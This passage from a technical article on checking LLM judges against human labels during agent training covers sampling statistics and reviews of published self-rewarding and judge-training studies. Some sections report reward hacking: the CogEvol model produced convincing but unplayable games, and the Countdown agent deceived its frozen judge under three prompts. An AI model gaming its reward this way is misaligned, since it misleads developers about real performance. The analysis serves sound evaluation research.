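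The same method can help explain a fall in agreement. If the saved starting agent and the current agent attempt the same new tasks, the developer can see whether agreement fell because of the tasks or because of the current agent's way of doing them. Suppose the shopping agent's original judge agrees with people on 82% of the core set. On the new tasks, it agrees with people on 80% of the starting agent's runs but only 70% of the current agent's. About 2 points of the 12-point fall then come from the tasks and 10 from the change in the agent.

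### Renewing labels in deployed systems

Netflix uses judges to check short explanations of why it recommends a film or series. A rejected explanation goes back to the model that wrote it with the judge's reason, and the system drops it if the third revision also fails. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how people label a new sample of about 300 explanations each week. Each sample contains fixed proportions of explanations that were accepted at once, accepted after revision, and dropped. It also includes more explanations for newer titles, where Kong and colleagues expect problems to appear first.

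At least three people label each explanation, and the majority verdict is the reference. The researchers then score the judge and each rater against that reference, for example by the share of bad explanations that they reject. The judge passes if its score $M(J)$ satisfies

$$M(J) \ge \text{mean}(M(H)) - 2\,\text{sd}(M(H))$$

where $M(H)$ are the raters' scores. The same test applies separately to new titles. When a batch is harder, people disagree more and the band widens, so the judge isn't penalised for items that people also find difficult.

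With few raters, the band can be very unstable. If three raters score 85%, 86% and 87%, the judge needs at least 84%. If they score 82%, 84% and 92%, the average is still 86%, but the judge needs only about 75%. One careless rater can therefore make the test much easier to pass. However, each rater's own vote counts towards the majority, as in *TASTE*, which inflates the raters' scores and makes the test stricter.

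The judge stayed within the band in every weekly sample during a five-week test, so the procedure has never triggered a revision in live use. The test showed that weekly labelling is practical, but not that it would catch a judge getting worse. Reading the labelled explanations also revealed problems that the metrics missed, such as comparisons between stand-up comedy specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural settings.

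Each week's labels go into the data for tuning and validating the judge. This uses expensive labels well, but a developer who wants to re-score a slice later has to keep some of its tasks out of training.

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes Meta's system for evaluating customer-service agents. The system tests each new version of the judge on a static, expert-approved set and adds new items from live conversations to separate gold sets, which are used to test human raters and revise the judges. The judge and a human reviewer label each conversation independently. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning. The best annotators check a sample of these decisions, and a smaller group of experts can overrule them.

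Luo and Gao measure the judge by its net detection rate, which is the share of real cases it detects minus the share of other cases it wrongly flags. A rate of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing. In the first audit of live conversations, the rate was −0.022 for failures caused by the agent's own limitations. The judge had been in use for over a year, and every metric for its individual components had looked acceptable. In later audits, the rate rose to 0.22, 0.33 and 0.55.

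The researchers also revised the guidelines, retrained raters and changed the audit samples during this period, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the better judge. The improvement later levelled off. Eventually the human reviewers' labels no longer differed from the audit's on any measure, and Luo and Gao stopped treating the audit as a test of those reviewers. An audit whose results always agree with the labels it checks may no longer be independent of them.

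The first stage has a similar weakness. When the judge and the first reviewer agree, their shared answer becomes the label, even if both are wrong. So in a fresh slice meant to test a reward, a second person should also check some of the runs where the judge and reviewer agree.

The net detection rate is useful for comparing slices because it doesn't depend on how common each class is. The Matthews correlation and kappa both do, so they can fall on fresh slices simply because the agent has improved.

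Neither of these systems uses the judge's verdicts to train the agent. Training may change an agent's outputs faster than new titles or customers do, so a weekly schedule may be too slow.

### Comparing judge versions on old and new items

If both the judge and the items have changed, a single agreement figure can't show which change affected agreement. The developer can separate the two effects by saving the old judge and having it score the new items too. Suppose the shopping agent's core set contains 400 runs from before training, and people label 200 new runs after five iterations. Both the saved judge and the current one would then score those 200 runs.

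| Judge version | Old items (core set) | New items (fresh slice) |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 82% | 70% |
| New judge | 81% | 75% |

A developer who tested the old judge only on the old items and the new judge only on the new items would see agreement fall from 82% to 75% and might blame the update. But the update raised agreement on the new items by 5 points and lowered it on the old ones by only 1 point. Restoring the old judge would make the reward less accurate on the agent's current outputs.

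The 7-point fall can be split in two ways:

$$-7 = (70-82) + (75-70) = -12 + 5$$

$$-7 = (81-82) + (75-81) = -1 - 6$$

The first line changes the items and then the judge, while the second changes the judge first. They give different answers because the update helped more on new items than on old ones. Averaging them into one "effect of the update" adds nothing. The developer should compare the judges within each column to choose between them, and compare the columns within a judge's row to see how much harder the new items are for that judge.

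These comparisons also differ in precision. Within a column, both judges score the same items, so McNemar's test applies. If the new judge gained 20 matches on the fresh slice and lost 10, $z$ is $10/\sqrt{30} = 1.83$, which is moderate evidence of an improvement. If it lost 22 matches on the core set and gained 18, the upper limit on the drop is 3.6 points, which is within a 5-point tolerance. The comparison between columns is less precise because it uses separate sets of items. For the old judge, the standard error of the 12-point difference is 3.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 19 points.

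The 5-point gain on new items is real only if the new judge wasn't trained on those items or on other attempts at the same tasks. Such overlap is a particular risk because developers often update a judge with labelled outputs from the current agent.

Each later slice adds a column, and each later judge adds a row. The developer should keep the slices separate from the core set and from each other, because merging the 200 new runs with the 400 old ones would lower the old judge's agreement from 82% to 78% even though the judge hadn't changed.

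With a hosted judge, the provider may have withdrawn the old version by the time the new items arrive. The developer then has only three of the four figures and can't tell how the update affected agreement on new items. The developer can guard against this by having the current judge score a large pool of the agent's outputs at every iteration and saving the verdicts, so that people can label some of those outputs later.

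### When new items are harder for people too

The new runs may be harder to judge, so the 12-point difference in the old judge's row doesn't prove that the agent has found weaknesses in the judge. Llama 2's developers could see how strongly difficulty affects accuracy because their annotators also recorded how much better the preferred answer was. The figures below are for the helpfulness reward model on Meta's own helpfulness test data.

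| How much better the preferred answer was | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% |

As the chat models improved, the share of close comparisons rose sharply, because annotators more often had to choose between two good answers. Suppose each of the four classes at first makes up a quarter of the comparisons. The accuracies in the table then give an overall accuracy of about 66%. If the shares later become 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, overall accuracy falls to about 62%, even though the reward model is as accurate as before within every class.

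If labellers record how clear each case is, the developer can calculate agreement within each clarity class and combine the results using the same class proportions for every slice. This only works if labellers use the classes consistently, and it can't correct for differences within a class.

Each slice should also have its own estimate of the agreement ceiling, from a random subset that two people label independently. Suppose two people agree on 89% of the old runs, which puts the ceiling between 89% and 94% by the formula given earlier. The old judge's 82% agreement on those runs is therefore 7 to 12 points below the ceiling. The table shows two possible results for the fresh slice, where the same judge has 70% agreement.

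| Two people agree on | Agreement ceiling | Old judge's distance below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 88% of new runs | 88% to 94% | 18 to 24 points |
| 78% of new runs | 78% to 87% | 8 to 17 points |

In the first case, people find the new runs about as easy to judge as the old ones, so the judge is specifically worse at judging the new ones. In the second, greater disagreement among people could explain most of the fall. The ranges overlap too much to show which case applies, and with 100 doubly labelled runs, the 78% has a standard error of about 4 points. A better next step would be to collect more labels on the disputed runs or look for missing information in the records.

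People may also have changed their standards between the two batches. Mixing unmarked core items into each new batch, as in the trend scoring described earlier, helps detect this.

If the judge is frozen and the fresh slice reveals a real problem, the developer has no earlier judge to restore, but can return to an earlier version of the agent, improve the judge or end the training run. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* suggests recalibrating its judge on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. That would correct scores that are too high overall, but it wouldn't fix a judge that scores wrong answers above right ones, because this kind of recalibration preserves the order of the answers.

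### Dividing a fixed label budget

The core set shows whether an update has made the judge worse on familiar outputs, while fresh slices show how well it rates the agent's current outputs. With a fixed budget, adding labels to one leaves fewer for the other. Suppose the developer can collect 1,000 labels over ten iterations, which takes about 333 hours at 20 minutes per label. The table shows roughly how large a fall in agreement must be for a single comparison to detect it with 80% power at the one-sided 5% level.

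| Runs in core set | Runs in each of ten fresh slices | Fall on the core set after an update | Fall from the core set to one slice | Fall from the core set to three pooled slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 5.5 points | 15 points | 10 points |
| 400 | 60 | 3.9 points | 16 points | 10 points |
| 700 | 30 | 3.0 points | 23 points | 13 points |

The core-set column assumes that 10% of verdicts change. The last two columns assume that the judge starts at 82% agreement, and use the method given in the section on sample sizes for separate sets of items.

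For a trained judge, 400 core items and 600 fresh ones is a sensible split. Increasing the core set from 200 to 400 items makes the check on it much more sensitive and hardly affects the fresh comparisons, because the core set is also the baseline for every slice. With more than 400 core items, the fresh slices become too small. Estimating each slice's ceiling requires second labels, which also come out of the budget, so the developer may prefer to estimate it for three slices together.

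A frozen judge needs a smaller core set because it can't lose agreement on old items. The developer can check that the judge is unchanged by comparing its verdicts on unlabelled runs with saved ones, so the core labels serve only as a baseline, for which 200 are enough.

Pooling three slices reduces noise, but changes take longer to show. If the judge's errors appear suddenly in the latest slice, averaging it with the previous two hides part of the fall in agreement. The developer should therefore check each slice for very large changes and use the pooled figure to find smaller ones.

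It is better to label larger slices in the first few iterations and keep perhaps 100 labels in reserve for later surprises. Most of the rise in the false-positive rate of Wang's 3B judge came early in training, so a developer who waited until step 75 of 150 to label the first slice would have found the problem far too late.

Unlabelled outputs can help the developer decide when to use that reserve. A jump in the length of runs, or in the share the judge accepts, is a good reason to label more of them. LeVine and colleagues also tested a score for recognising unfamiliar items that uses only the reward model's own outputs. It ranked a pair of translated summaries as more unusual than an English pair about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is too unreliable for single items, but an average over hundreds of runs could reveal a gradual change. Such a change would show only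 that the outputs look different, so people would still have to label some of them to find out whether the judge gets them wrong.

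## What training runs that tracked judge–human agreement found

Few published training runs have scored human-labelled items with every version of the judge. The two best known are from 2024, and both trained chat models that also served as their own judges. Their test items were answers written by people, so each test set resembles a core set with none of the agent's own outputs.

### Self-Rewarding: a small rise over three iterations

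Yuan and colleagues took their human labels from Open Assistant, a public collection of questions, each with several answers that people had written and ranked. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 of the best answers and on 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. In each of two further rounds, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each answer three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a training pair for direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The researchers tested each of the three models as a judge on 541 held-out examples.

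| Metric | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Questions with all answers in the human order | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Answers scored 5 out of 5 that people ranked first | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |
| Kendall's correlation | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.324 |

All five metrics were higher at the end than at the start, although two did not improve in the last iteration. The model saw no new examples of judging after iteration 1. Yuan and colleagues suggest that it became a better judge because it became better at following instructions in general.

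The pairwise accuracies look high next to the correlations. If ties count half, a Kendall correlation of 0.253 corresponds to an accuracy of about 63%, not the reported 79%, and 0.324 corresponds to 66%. Perhaps the accuracy figure leaves out ties or counts them as correct, or perhaps the correlations pool answers to different questions. Accuracy also depended heavily on the judge prompt. A baseline model without the scoring examples reached 65.1% with the study's prompt but only 26.6% with another, far below the 50% expected by chance. The changes in agreement between iterations are therefore easier to interpret than its absolute level.

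### Meta-Rewarding: a rise that did not last

Self-Rewarding does not train the model to judge after the first iteration. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* adds this training by having the same model compare its own judgements. The model, which started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, writes seven answers to each prompt and scores every answer eleven times. For the answer whose scores vary most, the model then acts as a "meta-judge". It reads two of its judgements at a time, in both orders, and decides which is more accurate. The best and worst judgements become a DPO pair that trains the judge, with no human labels used in this step.

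The researchers tested every version on 190 Open Assistant prompts with 580 answers ranked by people. The table also shows the agent's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that GPT-4 grades.

| Version | Agreement with people | Agreement without ties | Implied share of ties | Agent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 63.2% | 64.6% | 10% | 25.5% |
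| Iteration 1 | 57.7% | 62.0% | 35% | 27.9% |
| Iteration 2 | 66.6% | 68.3% | 9% | 32.7% |
| Iteration 3 | 63.4% | 65.2% | 12% | 35.5% |
| Iteration 4 | 63.0% | 64.8% | 13% | 39.4% |

The two agreement figures give the shares of ties if each tie counts as half an agreement, the rule the researchers state for their comparison with GPT-4. On that assumption, the iteration 1 judge gave tied scores for about a third of the pairs, even after averaging eleven scores.

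This changes how to interpret the 8.9-point rise in iteration 2. With about 600 pairs (an estimate explained below), correct pairs would have risen from roughly 240 to 372 and reversed pairs from 147 to 173, while ties would have fallen from 213 to 55. Excluding ties, the rise is only 6.4 points. The researchers noticed that the trained judge had started to give scores such as 4.75, which separate similar answers more finely, although the rubric asks for whole numbers.

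After iteration 2, agreement fell back to its starting level while the win rate kept rising. The researchers attribute the fall to a growing difference between the model's own answers and the human-written ones in the test set. Their baseline, Self-Rewarding, offers some support for this. It used the same starting model and the same control on answer length but no meta-judge, and its agreement also peaked in iteration 2 (63.0%, 64.1%, 60.2% and 61.5% over four iterations). Both methods trained only on answers in iterations 3 and 4, so the judge training can't be the whole explanation.

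On 170 pairs of answers from the starting model, the Meta-Rewarding judge agreed with GPT-4 successively on 56.5%, 55.1%, 58.6% and 57.4%, and the baseline on 56.5%, 52.7%, 55.7% and 53.0%. The standard error is nearly 4 points, so these figures show no trend, and only one of the eight (58.6%) is more than two standard errors above the 50% expected by chance.

In another test, each judge picked the best and worst of seven answers, and GPT-4 then compared the two. Agreement between the judge and GPT-4 rose from 60.1% to 64.5% under Meta-Rewarding and from 55.2% to 64.4% in the baseline. But each judge chose its own pairs, so later judges may have chosen easier ones.

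The clearest change in the judge was that it scored more generously, which no agreement figure shows. When successive judges scored answers from the starting model, the average rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5 in two iterations. Because the same model wrote the answers every time, the rise came from the judge. It probably began with the meta-judge, which preferred the judgement with the higher score in 63% of cases in the first iteration and 98% in the second. Logging the average score on a fixed set of answers would have revealed this without any human labels.

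### Which changes exceed sampling error

Neither study reports how many pairs its test set contained, but the number of answers sets a minimum. Two answers to a prompt form one pair, three form three and four form six. The total is smallest when the answers are spread evenly across the prompts, so Meta-Rewarding's 580 answers to 190 prompts give at least 600 pairs.

Yuan and colleagues report an average of 2.85 answers per question. If their 541 examples are single answers, they cover about 190 questions and form at least 510 pairs. Both estimates assume people ranked all the answers without ties.

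The evidence for a change also depends on how many verdicts changed, which neither study reports. But the accuracies limit that number. A verdict can become right only if the old judge was wrong, and it can become wrong only if the new judge is wrong. For accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ that differ by $d$, the share of changed verdicts therefore can't exceed $(1-a_1)+(1-a_2)$. McNemar's $z$ is then at least

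$$z_{\min} = d\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{(1-a_1)+(1-a_2)}}$$

The table compares this lowest possible value with the value if 20% of the verdicts changed. The threshold is 1.96 because the changes go in both directions.

| Change | Points | Lowest possible $z$ | $z$ if 20% of verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding, iteration 1 to 2 | +1.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Self-Rewarding, iteration 2 to 3 | +1.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
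| Self-Rewarding, iteration 1 to 3 | +3.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Meta-Rewarding, start to iteration 1 | −5.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Meta-Rewarding, iteration 1 to 2 | +8.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Meta-Rewarding, iteration 2 to 4 | −3.7 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

These values are somewhat too high because pairs from the same question share answers. With a correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier example, every $z$ would be about a fifth lower.

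The 8.9-point rise almost certainly exceeds sampling error, and the drop before it probably does too, but the individual steps in Self-Rewarding probably don't. The 1.3-point gain would be significant only if no more than about 2% of the verdicts had changed, which is unlikely after a full round of training. If each of the 541 examples is a whole question instead of one answer, the set has at least 1,460 pairs. The total rise of 3 points would then be significant if 20% of the verdicts had changed, but neither step alone would be.

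The later fall in Meta-Rewarding is the hardest to interpret. It is significant if fewer than 21% of the verdicts changed, or fewer than 13% after allowing for shared answers. Iteration 2 is also the best of four, so part of its lead is probably luck. Publishing the verdicts from each iteration would settle the question and take almost no effort.

### Later judges, and who labelled their test items

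More recent work also tests trained judges at every iteration, but mostly on labels that don't come only from people. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains three models together. A Challenger writes tasks, a Solver answers them, and a Judge scores the answers. The Judge is an 8-billion-parameter reward model that outputs only a number. The Challenger earns reward for tasks on which the Solver scores badly, and the Solver earns reward for answers that score well.

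The researchers assume in advance which answer is better in each pair used to train the Judge. In half the pairs, they assume the Solver's answer is better than the Challenger's answer to the same task. In the other half, they assume an answer assembled from solved subtasks is better than the Solver's direct answer. In iteration 1, Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with this assumption for 87.9% of the first kind of pair but only 21.1% of the second. By that measure, little more than half of the Judge's first training labels were right. From iteration 4 onwards, Opus agreed with most labels of both kinds.

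Chu and colleagues tested the Judge from every iteration on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, and its average accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.0%. Accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9% on hard pairs, where the better answer has the plainer style, but fell from 97.4% to 96.7% on easy pairs, where the better answer also looks more polished. The Judge seems to have become less influenced by style, which is valuable in a reward. However, the paper doesn't say who labelled RM-Bench, and the benchmark contains none of the Solver's answers.

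Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, trained a model to judge answers about images, but did not train an agent. The model, Llama-3.2-11B, wrote its own training pairs, for example by inserting errors into an image description, and then learned from the judgements in which it had picked the intended answer. They tested it on two benchmarks after every iteration.

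| Benchmark | Start | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 38.3% | 45.2% | 52.1% | 48.8% | 53.8% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 49.9% | 51.9% | 52.1% | 53.8% | 53.9% |

The labels are only partly human. VL-RewardBench combines human-verified labels with labels from AI models, and Multimodal RewardBench combines expert judgements with known correct answers. Multimodal RewardBench has 5,211 pairs, enough to make differences of 1.7 to 2 points fairly reliable. Scores on it rose in iterations 1 and 3 but barely changed in iteration 2. Lin and colleagues also used these benchmarks to decide when to stop training, so the final scores aren't fully independent.

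The results were less even across subsets. On general questions in Multimodal RewardBench, the judge's accuracy was 59.0% at the start and 59.1% after four iterations. Within that category, it became better at recognising correct answers for images from one source (54% to 64%) and worse for images from another (58% to 52%). The researchers suspect that the second source contains a wider variety of images than their training data.

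*Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) tracked the error rates of a frozen judge, using a program instead of people to check the answers. Qwen 2.5 7B solved integration problems while a fixed copy of the same model marked the solutions. The judge's false-positive and false-negative rates were both around 10%, but the false-positive rate gradually rose while the false-negative rate stayed about the same. The model being trained still improved at integration. The program rejected some correct solutions for their formatting, which may account for part of the false-positive rate.

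None of these loops trained an agent that uses software, and only the two from 2024 compared a changing judge with purely human labels at each iteration.

### One check before training, or none

Agent developers more often validate the judge only once. *Darwin Mobile Agent* used 296 labelled phone runs to compare several judge prompts and amounts of history before training the agent on eight tasks. The best version reached 90% accuracy on the 147 English runs and 89% on the 149 Chinese ones.

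Each figure has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The figures are also probably a little too high, because the researchers used the same labels to choose the judge. The labelled runs predate training, so we can't tell from them whether the agent later learned to exploit the judge.

*CogEvol* (2026) gives an example of such exploitation. Its models generate slides and interactive web pages for teaching, and their reward combined fixed rules with a vision-language model's judgment. During training, one model learned to produce games that looked convincing but were unplayable. The developers then added a program that operates each page's controls and fails pages that don't react. On their benchmark, the exploiting model scored 18.8 out of 100 for games, and the released model scored 57.6.

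Human testers also compared pages from before and after the repair. The share of unusable pages fell from 25% to 10%, and the number of pages that testers couldn't start fell from 2 of 24 to 0 of 30. These samples are too small to prove much. If the two failures to start were distributed at random among all 54 pages, both would be among the 24 pre-repair pages about 19% of the time. If the percentages refer to the same pages (6 of 24 and 3 of 30), chance alone would produce an improvement at least that large about 14% of the time. The program's scores are stronger evidence that the repair worked, at least for the faults the program can detect.

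This kind of testing measures the quality of the agent's outputs, not the judge's agreement with people. *Rubric-Grounded RL*, described in the first section, did not independently measure its judge.

### Does higher agreement lead to a better agent?

Meta-Rewarding allows a rough test of whether an agent learns more from a judge that agrees with people more often, because each version of the model labelled the data that trained the next one. The table lists each judge's agreement with people beside the gain in win rate that followed.

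| Training round | Agreement, Meta-Rewarding | Gain in win rate | Agreement, baseline | Gain in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | +2.4 | 63.2% | +1.5 |
| 2 | 57.7% | +4.8 | 63.0% | +3.5 |
| 3 | 66.6% | +2.8 | 64.1% | +4.5 |
| 4 | 63.4% | +4.0 | 60.2% | +0.6 |

In Meta-Rewarding, the largest gain followed the judge with the lowest agreement, while in the baseline it followed the judge with the highest. Over all eight rounds, the correlation between agreement and gain is about −0.07, so using agreement on this test set to forecast the next gain would have worked no better than guessing. Eight noisy points can't rule out a real relationship, especially since the researchers changed the length control between rounds.

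One likely reason is that the test set contained human-written answers, while in training the judge ranked the model's own, which it could do adequately even if it judged human-written answers poorly. GPT-4 also decided the win rates, so the agent may have learned to write answers that a language model would rate more highly than a person would. Self-Rewarding provides at least some human evidence. The researchers compared answers to 50 instructions without knowing which model had written them, and later versions beat the starting model more often. Those answers had also become more than twice as long on average.

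Agreement also doesn't measure whether the judge's rewards give the agent anything to learn from. Suppose the shopping agent attempts a hard task eight times and never fills the cart correctly. A judge that agrees perfectly with people fails all eight attempts, and the agent learns nothing from eight equal rewards. A more lenient judge might pass the three attempts that ended with the right boots in the wrong size. Those three judgments are wrong, but they help the agent learn to find the right boots. The same leniency does harm later, because the agent gets no extra reward for correcting the size.

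Chu and colleagues train the Solver on the tasks where the Judge's scores differ most between answers. They cite a proof by Bae and colleagues that the variance of a task's rewards sets a minimum for the expected improvement from training on it. However, high variance helps only if the differences in score reflect quality, because an agent trained on random scores would learn nothing useful even if they varied widely.

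A single bias in a judge can also outweigh its good overall accuracy. The Meta-Rewarding researchers replaced their own judge with Starling-RM-34B, a strong external reward model. After one iteration, the model's win rate was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% when it judged its own answers and 25.5% before training. They suspect that the external model favoured long answers, which the benchmark's length correction penalises.

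There is also evidence that a better judge helps. In *J-Zero*, the Solver improved almost as much with a frozen Judge as with a trained one for three iterations, but then stopped improving with the frozen one. By the end, the Solver with the trained Judge scored 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers and 20.8 on open-ended ones, compared with 52.7 and 16.4 with the frozen Judge. Training a smaller Judge of 3 billion parameters also improved both scores, though by less on the checkable tasks. Language models graded the open-ended tasks, but most of the checkable ones have known answers, so the gain there can't easily be explained by the Judge and the grading models favouring the same kinds of answers.

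The most direct evidence comes from another experiment by Simonds and colleagues, on a number puzzle called Countdown. The agent has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7 to make 19, and a program can check every solution. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B four times with the same frozen judge but a different judging prompt each time. Early in training, the judge rejected nearly all wrong solutions under all four prompts, so an agreement check at that point would have shown little difference between them.

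The agent then found ways to deceive the judge under three of the prompts. The share of wrong solutions that the judge rejected dropped sharply, the judge's rewards no longer matched the program's, and the agent did poorly on the evaluation puzzles. Under the fourth and most explicit prompt, the judge kept rejecting wrong solutions throughout training. The agent improved by about 20% over the baseline, about as much as an agent trained on the program's rewards. The successful run differed from the others in the judge's false-positive rate on the agent's latest outputs, and this difference appeared only after training had begun.
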